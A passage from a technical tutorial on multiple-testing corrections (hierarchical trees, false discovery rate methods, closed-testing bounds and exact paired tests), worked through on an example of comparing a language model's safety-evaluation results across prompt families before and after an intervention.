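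In Bowers and colleagues' own results for scenario C, the inheritance procedure found slightly more leaves than their adjusted tree, although they write that it found less in all three scenarios. Only the version of their tree that recomputes its levels during testing did clearly better in scenario C, and they have withdrawn the theorem behind that version.

The unadjusted tree found 19.6 changed leaves in scenario B, with an FWER of 5.0%, and 8.1 in scenario C, with an FWER of 14.7%. Evaluators could rely on the lower rate only if they knew in advance that the changes fill exactly one half of the tree.

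Two simplifications make the exact counts unreliable. First, Bowers and colleagues drew the p-values from a formula that matches a real test's power at the 0.05 level but overstates it at stricter levels. In scenario B, the formula gives each changed leaf a 4.0% chance of passing Bonferroni's threshold for 256 leaves, but a normally distributed z-score with the same power at 0.05 would pass only 1.3% of the time. With such z-scores, Hommel's procedure would find fewer than two changed leaves instead of five. Second, they drew the p-values of parents and children independently. In real data, chance variation that lowers a leaf's p-value usually lowers those of the groups above it too, so the tree would lose fewer leaves on the way down. Both simplifications favour Hommel's procedure in scenario B, where its lead over the tree is largest.

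The tree's advantage in finding changed groups shrinks when the changes are scattered. In the National Job Corps simulation, 69 of the 99 training centres had real effects. Hommel's procedure found 0.95 changed centres on average, compared with 0.59 for the adjusted tree and 0.39 for the inheritance procedure. Hommel's procedure found at least one changed centre in 70% of simulations, compared with 46% for the adjusted tree. Both tree methods identified about 1.25 changed regions. Because a changed centre implies a changed region, Hommel's findings imply up to 0.95 changed regions, so the tree methods had only a modest lead on regions.

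These results partly agree with Meinshausen's conclusions in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*. The large gain for groups appears when changes cluster in the tree, but his claim that the tree roughly matches Holm's procedure for single variables looks optimistic. Wilson claims more cautiously that hierarchies of hypotheses can increase power "against certain alternatives".

### The recount in 25 real trials

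Bowers and colleagues also applied the methods to their 25 education trials, with the number of credits each student earned as the outcome. The unadjusted tree detected changes in 42 blocks, Hommel's procedure in 34 and the inheritance procedure in 32. Nobody knows which blocks really changed in these trials, so the counts can't show which findings are correct.

After the August 2026 correction, the tree no longer finds more than Hommel's procedure. The earlier count of 42 detections came from testing every node at 0.05, which the corrected error loads don't justify. Bowers and colleagues calculate that at most 33 of those detections can remain at the corrected levels, while Hommel's procedure finds 34. They are still recomputing the comparison, and the tree's final count may be lower.

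Half of the tree's 42 detections came from one trial, CUNY Start, where the tree and Hommel's procedure both detected all 21 blocks. The programme replaced ordinary courses with intensive preparatory ones, so 89% of its students earned no credits, compared with 34% of the control group. Any reasonable method would find an effect that large. In the other 24 trials, the tree's original lead over Hommel was 21 blocks to 13, which came from one or two extra blocks in each of six trials.

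The tree did detect some effects that no flat correction could locate. In 11 trials, it rejected the hypothesis of no effect anywhere, testing at the full 0.05 level that the root keeps under every version of the method. Hommel's procedure found an effect in at least one block in seven of these trials. In the other four, including the real Detroit Promise trial, the evaluator could report only that the programme had an effect somewhere. The tree could not get past the root in Detroit, where the blocks had a median of 20 students and the test of the whole trial had a p-value of 0.04.

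### Dilution and cancellation at the root

Pooling suits the changes considered so far, most of which were individually weak and in the same direction, but it can hide a single large change. Suppose one of the 16 slices in the running example has a z-score of 4.5 and the others are at 0. Holm's procedure rejects that slice's null hypothesis because its p-value of 0.000007 is far below the first threshold of 0.0031. At the root of the tree, however, the pooled z-score is 4.5/√16 = 1.125, with a p-value of 0.26, so the evaluator stops there and reports no changes.

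Skipping the root test doesn't solve the problem. In the slice's own domain, the pooled z-score is 4.5/√4 = 2.25, which gives a p-value of 0.024, above the domain's level of 0.0125. If all the other slices have z-scores of 0, a lone changed slice needs a z-score of 1.96 × √k to make a node with k slices significant at 0.05. That is 7.84 for the whole suite of 16 slices and 19.6 for a suite of 100, where about 3.5 would be enough for Holm's procedure.

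The descent can stop even when many slices changed by a large amount, because increases and decreases cancel in the average. Ehm and colleagues simulated a signal that swings above and below zero, like the difference between two brain recordings. They measured it at 1,024 time points and ran the search 10,000 times. The signal was strong in both halves, but its average over the whole period was only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. At that distance, a two-sided test at 0.05 rejects about 22% of the time, so the search often ended at the root. A variant that began with Holm's procedure on the two halves was better at finding the broader swings, but the ordinary tree was better at finding short, sharp ones, because the variant stops whenever one of two neighbouring intervals shows no effect.

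Ehm and colleagues point out that Holm's procedure starts with its strictest test, so it may stop at once and give no information, while the tree starts with its most lenient test. Starting leniently helps only if the test statistic at the root responds to the kind of change the intervention caused.

### Choosing the node test

The tree can use any valid test of the node null, not just pooled z-scores, so an evaluator can choose one in which opposite changes don't cancel. The next table gives the power of three tests at the root of the 16-slice suite, at the 0.05 level. These figures are for independent slices whose z-scores are normally distributed around the averages shown, with all other slices unchanged. The Simes figures are lower bounds because they are calculated from the smallest p-value alone.

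| Average z-scores of the changed slices | Pooled z-score | Sum of squares | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slice at 4.5 | 20% | 82% | 94% |
| Four fraud families at 2.5, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 | 62% | 84% | 70% |
| The same, plus a mirror image in self-harm | 5% | over 99% | 91% |
| All 16 slices at 0.8 | 89% | 45% | 22% |

The pooled z-score is the best choice when every part of the suite shifts slightly in the same direction, as might happen if a new system prompt made a model slightly more cautious in general. It performs badly when only one part changes. When changes cancel exactly, its chance of detecting them is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

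Changes in opposite directions add up in the sum of squared z-scores instead of cancelling. In the running example, this test gives a p-value of 0.014 for the whole suite, compared with 0.023 for the pooled score. It also gives less weight to several small shifts that happen to agree, so the p-value for the unchanged cyber domain is 0.26 instead of 0.032. Fraud's p-value rises too, from 0.000005 to 0.0003, but remains well below the 0.0125 level.

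A lone change can still be lost in the sum of squares, because every unchanged slice adds about 1 to the total and makes it more variable. In a suite of 160 slices, the sum of squares has only about 30% power to detect one slice at 4.5, while the Simes test still has at least 82%. The earlier example is misleading because it sets all the other slices to exactly 0. Its sum of squares is 20.25, below the cut-off of 26.3, but 15 unchanged slices would normally add about 15 and take the total above the cut-off.

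The Simes test is best for a single change and worst for many small ones. The first step of Hommel's procedure showed that it does not reject the root in the running example, so the evaluator would never reach the fraud domain.

Using the smallest p-value throughout the tree also removes the reason for having one. Under Meinshausen's levels, the evaluator tests a node with k of the suite's L slices at αk/L. Bonferroni's test then rejects the node if any slice in it has a p-value of at most

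(αk/L)/k = α/L.

The k cancels, so the threshold is the same at every node. The tree therefore reports the same slices as the plain Bonferroni correction, plus the groups that contain them. The Simes test can add a few groups that have several small p-values, but most of the tree's advantage in finding groups comes from tests that combine weak evidence.

An evaluator who can't predict the pattern of change could run two root tests, such as the pooled z-score and the sum of squares, at 0.025 each and continue if either rejects. By Boole's inequality, the combined test is valid at 0.05. The pooled z-score would then have to reach 2.24 instead of 1.96, and the running example's 2.275 would just pass. The evaluator must choose the tests before seeing the results, since picking the more favourable one afterwards would raise the false-alarm rate.

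### Tests that look beyond the average

Bowers and colleagues propose a test that responds to any difference between two groups' outcomes, not only a difference in their averages. It gives each person six scores: the outcome itself, its rank, its average distance from the other outcomes in the block, the same average for ranks, its largest distance from any other outcome, and a transformed version of the outcome that reduces the influence of extreme values. The test checks whether the treated and untreated groups differ on any combination of the six. It could detect a treatment that helps some people and harms others in the same block, leaving the average unchanged.

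They also intend this test to prevent positive effects in some blocks from cancelling negative effects in others. Whether it does so depends on how many people in each block receive the treatment. Suppose the treatment shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. Let w be the average distance between two people in the same group and b the average distance between a treated and an untreated person. If a share q of a large block is treated, the treated group's average distance score exceeds the untreated group's by

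(1 − 2q)(b − w).

When fewer than half are treated, this difference is positive whether the treatment raised or lowered outcomes, so opposite effects in different blocks reinforce each other. With equal groups, q is 0.5 and the difference is zero, so the average-distance score can't reveal effects that cancel. A comparison of a model's answers to the same prompts before and after an intervention always has equal groups. If a grader marks each answer only as safe or unsafe, the test also has nothing beyond the average to detect within a slice. For that kind of data, the sum of squares is a simpler way to protect against cancellation between slices.

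### Testing the slices of a group together

Grouping slices can also help identify individual changed slices without a root test. *BOOST* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) divides α among groups of hypotheses that the analyst fixes in advance. Within each group, the analyst may use any rule that keeps the FWER at or below the group's share of α, whichever hypotheses in the group are true. By Boole's inequality, the total FWER is then at most α, however the groups depend on each other.

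Dubey and Huo use a computer to search, within each group, for the rule that gives the highest average number of correct rejections when every hypothesis in the group is false, while keeping the group's FWER within its share. They assume that the p-values in a group are independent and that the analyst knows, or can estimate from separate data, how p-values are distributed when there is a real effect. The rule uses all the group's p-values together, so strong evidence for one hypothesis can make it easier to reject others in the group.

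They tested this on 30 hypotheses in ten groups of three, five of which contained only real effects. When each real effect had an average z-score of 2.5, their method detected 46% of them and Hommel's procedure detected 36%. The advantage was smaller when the effects were very weak (0.7 percentage points at an average z-score of 0.5) or very strong (2.6 points at 4.0).

The gain depends on how well the groups match the pattern of change. Dubey and Huo moved some of the 15 real effects into the other groups, one at a time. For average z-scores of 1.5 or less, their method stayed ahead even with seven moved. At 2.5, it stayed ahead with up to three moved, and at 4.0, moving one removed its lead. Larger groups helped more when all 24 hypotheses were false. Power rose from 29% for groups of three to 48% for groups of twelve, compared with 24% for Hommel's procedure. The rule is designed for this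 situation, so this is also the comparison most favourable to it.

On real data, the method rejected 749 hypotheses about gene activity in three types of blood cell, and Holm's procedure rejected 722. In headline experiments from the website Upworthy, the method rejected 137 and Holm's procedure rejected 100. These counts have no proven limit on false rejections. Each Upworthy group compares three headlines with the same fourth one, so its p-values are correlated, but the rule assumes they are independent. Dubey and Huo report correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 within groups and say an analyst would have to recalibrate the rule before using it to confirm findings.

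The same division of α works with simpler rules, and it lets the evaluator name a fraud family in the running example. Suppose each domain gets a quarter of 0.05, and the evaluator runs closed testing within each domain, using pooled z-scores as local tests at 0.0125. The threshold for each local test is a z-score of 2.498. The strongest fraud family barely passes on its own, with 2.5. Every set of two, three or four fraud families that contains it also passes, with a pooled z-score of at least 3.18. The other three families fail their individual tests. If the slices within each domain are independent, the evaluator can report the fraud domain and the strongest family with an FWER of at most 5% for the whole suite.

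Holm's procedure, Hommel's procedure and the corrected trees could not identify this family as changed. They required a z-score of about 2.9 or more, or a low enough planned power, because they did not count the evidence from its neighbours. Counting that evidence helps only if the neighbours changed too. If one fraud family had a z-score of 4.5 and the other three were at 0, the pooled z-score would be 2.25, and closed testing within the domain would miss a change that Holm's procedure finds at its first step.

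## What can be claimed with looser guarantees or with groups chosen afterwards?

With strong control, the evaluator of the 16-slice suite can report the fraud domain and at most one of its four changed families. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the FWER allows a longer list with a few mistakes in it.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The usual way to control the FDR is the procedure of Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), which has the same thresholds as the Simes test:

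1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and so on up to α.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold. Reject its null hypothesis and all those before it.

On Hommel's ten p-values, which range from 0.0021 to 0.0605, Holm's procedure rejected one null hypothesis and Hommel's rejected three. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which has a looser guarantee, rejects eight, because the eighth-smallest p-value, 0.0352, is below 8 × 0.05/10 = 0.04.

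*A New Approach for Large Scale Multiple Testing* (Guo, Lynch and Romano, 2018) notes that a Benjamini-Hochberg list with R rejections is the same as a Bonferroni list at level R × α. Here, with eight rejections and α = 0.05, the Bonferroni level is 0.4, which allows at most 0.4 false rejections on average.

Hommel criticised this exploratory rule because most of its lists contain an error when 50 of 100 slices have changed. But the errors usually make up only a small part of a list. Hemerik explains that if the p-values of the unchanged slices are independent, the FDR is at most α times the share of unchanged slices. In Hommel's case, this bound is 2.5%.

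The method also allows certain forms of positive dependence. A stricter version allows arbitrary dependence by lowering the thresholds in the same way as the robust version of Hommel's procedure.

In the 16-slice suite, the procedure rejects nothing at an FDR of 5%. At 20%, the fourth threshold is 4 × 0.2/16 = 0.05, just above the p-value of the weakest fraud family, so the evaluator can list all four fraud families and nothing else. In other data, a looser guarantee can let in more false findings. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes an audit of language models on datasets with planted effects, where replacing Bonferroni with Holm changed almost nothing. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but with much lower precision.

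### Which discoveries does the rate count?

*Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) extended false discovery rate (FDR) control to trees of hypotheses. The evaluator tests the root, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to its children, and then applies it separately to the children of each rejected node, always at the same level q.

With q = 0.05 and pooled z-scores, this procedure makes six rejections on the running example, all of them correct. The suite passes with a p-value of 0.023. Among the domains, fraud passes and cyber fails, because cyber's p-value of 0.032 is above the second threshold of 0.025. Within fraud, the largest of the four p-values is 0.0455, which is below the last threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator rejects all four families.

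But the FDR over the whole tree is typically controlled at three times q, or 15% here, according to Sankaran's documentation for an R implementation. To bring that down to 5%, the evaluator would have to set q to about 0.017 and would stop at the suite. *Hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) adds that Yekutieli's results rely on very strong independence assumptions, which fail when the same data go into the tests of parents and children. Pooled z-scores violate these assumptions because each parent's score is computed from its children's data.

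An FDR on a tree is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which rejections it counts. Suppose the evaluator rejects the suite, the fraud domain and two fraud families, one of which did not change. One of the four rejections is false. But the suite and the domain are correct rejections because they contain the family that changed, and among the deepest rejections, one of two is false. Counting correct rejections higher in the tree makes the share of errors look smaller. The proven bound for the deepest rejections in Yekutieli's procedure is therefore looser than the one for the whole tree, and it grows with the number of levels.

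Controlling the false discovery rate among single slices doesn't protect claims about domains either. Bogomolov and colleagues describe a case where most of the true discoveries are in one group and the few false ones are scattered over others. For example, if 95 correct findings are all in fraud and five false ones are in five other domains, only 5% of the listed slices are wrong, but five of the six listed domains are wrong.

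### An error rate for each level

Bogomolov and colleagues therefore define a separate rate for each level of the tree. For the families, they calculate the share of false rejections among the rejected families in each rejected domain, counting it as zero if no family was rejected, and average these shares over the rejected domains. In a deeper tree, the averaging continues up to the root. The rate is the expected value of the result. If the evaluator rejects four changed families in fraud and one unchanged family in cyber, the shares are 0 and 1, so the average is 50%, although only one of the five families was rejected falsely.

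Their procedure, TreeBH, controls this rate at every level:

1. Test the root at level q and stop if the test does not reject it.
2. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the root's children at level q.
3. Below each rejected node, apply the procedure to its children at a reduced level. To get that level, multiply q by the proportion of siblings rejected at each step on the way down, including the node itself.
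4. Continue until there are no new rejections or no deeper nodes.

The reduction in step 3 compensates for looking only inside the most promising groups. If all four domains are rejected, there was no selection among them and their families keep the full level. In the running example, only one domain in four is rejected, so the level for the fraud families is 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

| p-value of fraud family | Threshold in Yekutieli's procedure | Threshold in TreeBH |
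|---|---|---|
| 0.0124 | 0.0125 | 0.0031 |
| 0.0164 | 0.0250 | 0.0063 |
| 0.0278 | 0.0375 | 0.0094 |
| 0.0455 | 0.0500 | 0.0125 |

TreeBH rejects none of the families, so the evaluator can report only the fraud domain, and even that result depends on the node test. The proofs require a parent's p-value to be a combination of its children's p-values that never falls when one of them rises. Pooled z-scores don't meet this requirement, because two slices with the same two-sided p-value can push the sum in opposite directions. The sum of squared z-scores meets it, and the evaluator can use it to reach the fraud domain if the slices are independent. The main version of TreeBH computes every parent's p-value with the Simes method, which allows positive dependence. This gives the suite a p-value of 0.13, so the evaluator stops at the suite and can't report the fraud domain.

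TreeBH does better where groups are uniform. Bogomolov and colleagues simulated 600 hypotheses in three levels, with many groups in which all or none of the effects were real. TreeBH had the highest power at the two lower levels. At the top level, only the plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure clearly had more power, but it did not control the FDR there.

### Graphs, filters and splits

Ramdas, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *DAGGER*, extend FDR control to directed acyclic graphs, in which a node can have several parents, as a prompt family would if it belonged to two domains. The evaluator tests a node only after rejecting all its parents. On a tree, the method reduces to an earlier one by Lynch and Guo (2016). A node with k of the L leaves below it has the level

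α × k/L × (n + r + R − 1)/n,

where n is the number of nodes in its branch including itself, R is the number of rejections at higher levels and r is the number at its own depth. The first part is Meinshausen's level, and the last factor raises it as rejections accumulate.

After rejecting the suite and fraud, the evaluator can reject one fraud family if its p-value is at most 0.0094, or two if both are at most 0.0125. These thresholds are about three and four times Meinshausen's 0.0031, but the two smallest p-values are 0.0124 and 0.0164, so the evaluator can't reject any family. The thresholds are valid if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. For pooled z-scores, Ramdas and colleagues prove error control only for a stricter version of the procedure.

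An evaluator might also run the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on all 21 nodes and then delete every rejected node that has another rejected node below it. Bogomolov and Nandi (2025), in *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing*, warn that such filtering can push the FDR above its target. At an FDR of 15%, the procedure rejects seven nodes in the running example: the suite, fraud, cyber and the four fraud families. The p-value cut-off is 0.0455, so if nothing had changed, about 21 × 0.0455 = 0.96 nodes would pass it by chance. That is 14% of the seven original rejections but 19% of the five left after filtering, which are the four fraud families and the false finding in cyber.

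*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) introduced Focused BH, which does this calculation with the filtered list from the start. It lowers the cut-off until the estimated share is within the target. In the example, only the fraud domain remains as a finding. The method controls the FDR of the deepest rejections in any tree if the p-values are positively dependent.

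Bogomolov and Nandi add weights that lower the p-values in groups where an estimate suggests that many hypotheses are false, and their simulations show that this can raise power considerably. They don't use the estimate for small groups, where it is unreliable, and a domain with four families may well be too small for it.

One can also test whether the slices in a branch changed by different amounts. *Controlling the False Split Rate in Tree-Based Aggregation* (Shao, Bien and Javanmard, 2024) uses the null hypothesis that all leaves below a node share the same value, whatever that value is. If a new system prompt made every family safer by exactly five points, the suite's node null would be false, but this hypothesis would be true and a single number would describe the change.

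The false split rate of Shao and colleagues is the expected share of unnecessary splits among all splits between groups of leaves. In a binary tree it equals the FDR. In other trees, one false rejection can create many unnecessary groups. In their example, two of the 44 rejected nodes (4.5%) are false rejections, but these two account for 80 of the 160 splits.

### A bound for every group at once

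The guarantee from each of these procedures applies to the whole list it returns. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, note that selecting only some hypotheses from an FDR-controlled list can raise the FDR above its level. An evaluator with 40 findings who picks the three about self-harm can't assume that 5% of those are false on average. Choosing which groups to test after seeing the results is no better. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, calls this "hypothesizing after the results are known".

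In Goeman and Solari's method, the evaluator chooses any group of slices, at any time and for any reason, and closed testing then gives a lower bound on how many of them changed. All the bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, so the guarantee holds however the evaluator chose the group.

Let S be a group of slices, and let t(S) be the size of the largest set within S for which closed testing does not reject "nothing changed". The lower bound on the number of changed slices in S is

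d(S) = |S| − t(S),

where |S| is the number of slices in S.

The proof follows from the strong error control of closed testing, which has at least a 95% chance of rejecting no true hypothesis. When it rejects no true hypothesis, it has not rejected "nothing changed" for the set of all unchanged slices in S, so there are at most t(S) of them. The same event is used for every S, so the bounds hold simultaneously.

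The earlier example with p-values of 0.026, 0.028, 0.030 and 0.4, in which the Simes version rejected every pair among the first three slices but no single slice, gives these bounds:

| Group | Largest set not rejected | Slices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 1 | At least 0 |
| Slices 1 and 2 | 1 | At least 1 |
| Slices 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | At least 2 |
| Slices 3 and 4 | 2 | At least 0 |
| All four | 2 | At least 2 |

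The evaluator can claim that at least two of the first three slices changed, although Hommel's procedure can't name any of them. For the Simes version, Goeman and colleagues found a formula that avoids going through all the sets. If j is the number from Hommel's procedure, the size of the largest set that the Simes test does not reject, then

d(S) = max over u of (1 − u + the number of slices in S with p ≤ uα/j),

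where u runs from 1 to the size of S. In the table's example j is 2, so u = 2 gives a cut-off of 0.05. All three slices meet it, and the bound is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

So a flat method, like the tree, can report a domain without naming a slice, and it can make claims even about groups that nobody defined in advance. Its limitation is low power. In the running example, j is 16, and none of the fraud families has a p-value below 0.05/16 = 0.0031. For u = 4 the cut-off is 0.0125, but only one family meets it. The bound for the fraud domain is zero.

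The Simes bound is zero for every other group too. Goeman and colleagues show that the Simes bounds are positive for some group exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level α rejects at least one hypothesis, and here it rejects none. They also note that the bounds rarely go beyond Hommel's rejections when there are few hypotheses, but very often do when there are many.

The bounds added information beyond the individual rejections in only one of Hemerik's two datasets. Among 4,088 hypotheses about riboflavin production, Hommel's procedure rejected 54, while the bounds showed that at least 104 were false, including at least 90 of the 100 with the smallest p-values. For the house sales data, the bounds added nothing. They never add anything with Bonferroni local tests, because d(S) is then just the number of Holm's rejections in S.

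### Local tests that add up weak evidence

Fisher's test combines p-values by adding up −2 ln p, so several moderately small p-values can be significant together. Goeman and Solari apply it to 16 possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rejects none of the 16 hypotheses. But a researcher who notices that diarrhoea, nausea and stomatitis (an inflammation of the mouth) all have low p-values can group them afterwards and conclude that the drug causes at least one of the three. This conclusion assumes that the p-values are independent, which Goeman and Solari admit is disputable.

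In the running example, the Fisher version gives a lower bound of one changed fraud family, again assuming independent slices. This bound requires closed testing to reject every set that contains all four fraud families, which contribute 30.3 to the sum. It does so, with the narrowest margin for the set that adds the eight other slices with the largest p-values, where the sum is 39.9 and the cut-off is 36.4. The bound isn't two because the test doesn't reject the set made up of the three weaker families and five other slices, where the sum is 25.4 and the cut-off is 26.3.

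The evaluator knows that at least two slices in the whole suite changed, because every set of 15 slices passes its cut-off. The bound is no higher than two because the set of 14 that leaves out the two strongest fraud families does not pass. The evaluator also knows that at least one of the changed slices is in fraud. The corrected tree led to the same claim about fraud, but only because the evaluator had made fraud a node beforehand.

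Choosing groups afterwards usually reduces power. Goeman and Solari used data on the body measurements of 22 men, in which an automatic search had picked four of ten measurements as predictors of body mass. The lower bound on the number of relevant measurements among the four was one, but it would have been two if they had fixed the same four in advance. Knowledge of how the hypotheses are structured can recover some of the lost power. *Post hoc false positive control for spatially structured hypotheses* (2018) describes bounds that use the position of hypotheses in space or time, and reports that this information can make the bounds substantially more accurate.

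Swanson (2020), in *Localizing differences in smooths with simultaneous confidence bounds*, applied the Simes version to the walking patterns of children with cerebral palsy, recorded before and after surgery. For any part of the walking cycle, a clinician can read off a lower bound on the share of it in which the curves from before and after surgery differ, and can look at as many parts as they like.

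Recent work gives FDR methods some of the same freedom. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) extends closed testing to the FDR by replacing the yes-or-no local tests with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The analyst gets a collection of permitted lists of discoveries and may pick one after seeing the data. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) explains that the error level can also be chosen after seeing the data, under a slightly different definition of the FDR. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) presents an improved version of that procedure, but the choice of list is narrow because all the permitted lists have the same size.

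### Screening and release decisions

FDR control suits screening, where the evaluator will retest every finding on fresh prompts. A false finding then leads to one extra test, while the evaluator may never find a change that the screen missed. In the running example, the Benjamini-Hochberg list at 20% contains the four fraud families, which the evaluator retests in the second round. That round corrects for four tests instead of 16, which lowers Holm's first threshold from a z-score of 2.96 to 2.50.

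With 200 new prompts per family, effects as large as those first observed would give z-scores of about 3.5, 3.4, 3.1 and 2.8 on average. The true effects are probably somewhat smaller, because slices get onto such a list partly by luck. For the same reason, the second round can't reuse the first round's data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on auditing the failures of language models, likewise requires a separate validation step for slices found by looking at the outcomes.

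The simultaneous bounds help researchers plan a second round with a fixed budget. In the side-effects data, the bounds give at least two real effects among the three smallest p-values, four among the six smallest, and five among the ten smallest. The researcher can compare these options and choose one without weakening the 95% guarantee.

A release decision needs a stronger guarantee if it rests on particular claims that nobody will check first. The FDR is an average over many evaluations, so it can be 5% even if every finding is false in one evaluation out of 20. It also gives no guarantee about the one domain that the decision depends on. The evaluator therefore needs either strong control of the FWER, from the corrected tree or from Holm's or Hommel's procedure, or the simultaneous bounds, which carry the same 95% guarantee. In the running example, those methods support a decision based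 on a change somewhere in fraud. The list of four families happens to be correct, but the evaluator should not base a decision on it before the second round.

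## What makes a valid test for a language model's answers?

Every guarantee so far requires valid p-values. The running example took its 16 z-scores as given, but a z-score gives a valid p-value only if the differences vary by chance in the way the test assumes.

### Where the randomness comes from

The education trials that Bowers and colleagues analysed assigned the programme to people at random. If the programme had no effect, a different assignment would have left everyone's results the same. An analyst can therefore simulate many random assignments and count how often the difference between groups is at least as large as the real one. An evaluation has no random assignment, because every prompt goes to the model both before and after the intervention. The randomness has to come from the model's answers or from the choice of prompts.

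A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next. This randomness makes it possible to test a *fixed-prompt null*, the hypothesis that for every prompt in the slice, a safe answer is as likely after the intervention as before. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word, so its answers have almost no random variation, and a single changed answer is close to proof that the intervention had an effect.

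If the 100 prompts in a phishing family are a random sample of the phishing requests that people might send, the evaluator can test a *population null*, the hypothesis that the average safety rate over all such requests stayed the same. This hypothesis makes sense even at temperature 0, but testing it requires prompts sampled from a believable population, which isn't the case if someone just wrote all 100.

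*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for a single model's score, separating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general.

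The population null is usually the relevant one for a release decision, because users will send prompts that aren't in the suite. The fixed-prompt null is also nearly always false after fine-tuning, which probably shifts the chance of a safe answer slightly on most prompts. It is more realistic for a filter, which changes an answer only when something triggers it.

### The paired sign-flip test

The sign-flip test can be used for both hypotheses and doesn't assume a normal distribution:

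1. For each prompt, subtract the "before" mark from the "after" mark.
2. Add up the differences.
3. Flip the signs of some of the differences and add them up again. Do this for every possible pattern of flips, or for a large random sample of patterns.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns, including the original one, whose total is at least as far from zero as the real total.

Suppose four answers, graded on a five-point scale, changed by 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 5. Of the 16 ways to assign plus or minus signs to these changes, six give a total of at least 5 or at most −5, so the p-value is 6/16 = 0.375.

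*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package that tries every pattern for up to 12 prompts and samples patterns at random for larger sets. With B random patterns, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), so testing a family at the 0.0031 level requires at least 319 patterns, and a stable result requires several thousand.

The test is exact if the differences are independent and symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (2014) gives the same condition for sign flipping in general. Under the fixed-prompt null, the differences meet this condition if the model samples each answer separately, because swapping "before" and "after" does not change the probabilities. Under the population null, differences between yes/no marks meet it if the prompts are independent draws. Each of these differences is −1, 0 or 1, so an average of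 zero means that 1 and −1 are equally likely.

For graded scores, an average change of zero doesn't guarantee symmetry, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) lists symmetry as a separate assumption of the test. Suppose an intervention improves nine requests in ten by one point and worsens the tenth by nine points. The average change is zero, but a sample of 15 requests has a 21% chance of including none of the worsened ones. In that case, all 15 differences are 1, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis with a p-value of 0.00006.

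An evaluator may also want to test whether the average over these particular prompts stayed the same, even if some prompts got safer and others less safe. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the chances of a safe answer to prompt i before and after the intervention, flipping overstates the variance of the total by

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

on average. This can't be negative, so in large samples the test errs on the side of caution. NIST likewise found that the usual intervals are wider than necessary for accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

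### Too few changed answers

With yes/no marks, only answers whose mark changed affect the test, because the others have a difference of zero and flipping the sign of zero does nothing. The sign-flip test becomes the exact version of *McNemar's test*. If the null hypothesis is true, each changed mark is equally likely to have gone either way. The p-value is twice the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each changed mark, gives a result at least as lopsided in the observed direction.

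In the strongest fraud family, 18 answers became safe and 6 became unsafe. The exact p-value is 0.023, almost twice the 0.012 from the z-score. Closed testing within each domain identified this family because it passed a test at the 0.0125 level, which it would fail with the exact p-value.

If all n changed answers go the same way, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This sets a minimum number of changed answers for each level of the corrected tree:

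| Level | Node | Changed answers needed, all in one direction | Changed answers needed, with one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Whole suite | 6 | 9 |
| 0.0125 | Domain | 8 | 11 |
| 0.0042 | Family, with the higher leaf level | 9 | 13 |
| 0.0031 | Family | 10 | 14 |

This makes rare failures hard to study in single slices. Suppose the model answers 2 of the 100 prompts in each fraud family unsafely, and the fine-tune fixes them all. Each family then has two changed answers and a p-value of 0.5. The fraud domain has eight changed answers, just enough to reject its null at 0.0125, with a p-value of 0.008. If no answers changed elsewhere, the whole suite has the same eight changed answers and p-value, so the procedure also rejects the root's null and continues down the tree. To identify a changed family at the 0.0031 level, the evaluator would need about 500 prompts in it.

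A normal approximation can make the p-value too small when few answers change. If four answers out of 100 change, all in the same direction, the approximation gives a z-score of 2.03 and a p-value of 0.042. The exact p-value is 0.125, the probability that four fair coin tosses all match.

The exact test can also be too strict, because its p-value moves in large jumps and seldom lands near the chosen level. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that exact tests of this kind are overly conservative, while the false-positive rates of approximate tests often exceed the chosen level. They favour the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the strongest fraud family, it gives a p-value of 0.015. But mid-p doesn't guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within the chosen level. When five answers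 change, all in the same direction, it gives 0.031, although five coin tosses all match 6.25% of the time.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared these tests on simulated yes/no data to choose the defaults for the evalstats package. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test raised false alarms 1.0% of the time and mid-p 1.9%. The exact test detected real differences in 28% of cases and mid-p in 33%. Mid-p's false-alarm rate reached 7.7% in its worst setting, though with 300 runs per setting some of that may be chance. Arawjo recommends mid-p for yes/no data, but an evaluator who wants the proofs of strong control to apply needs the exact test.

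### What the correction does in small samples

Arawjo also simulated comparisons of 3 to 20 models on shared test items, correcting for all the pairs. When the models did not differ, the FWER depended heavily on the number of items:

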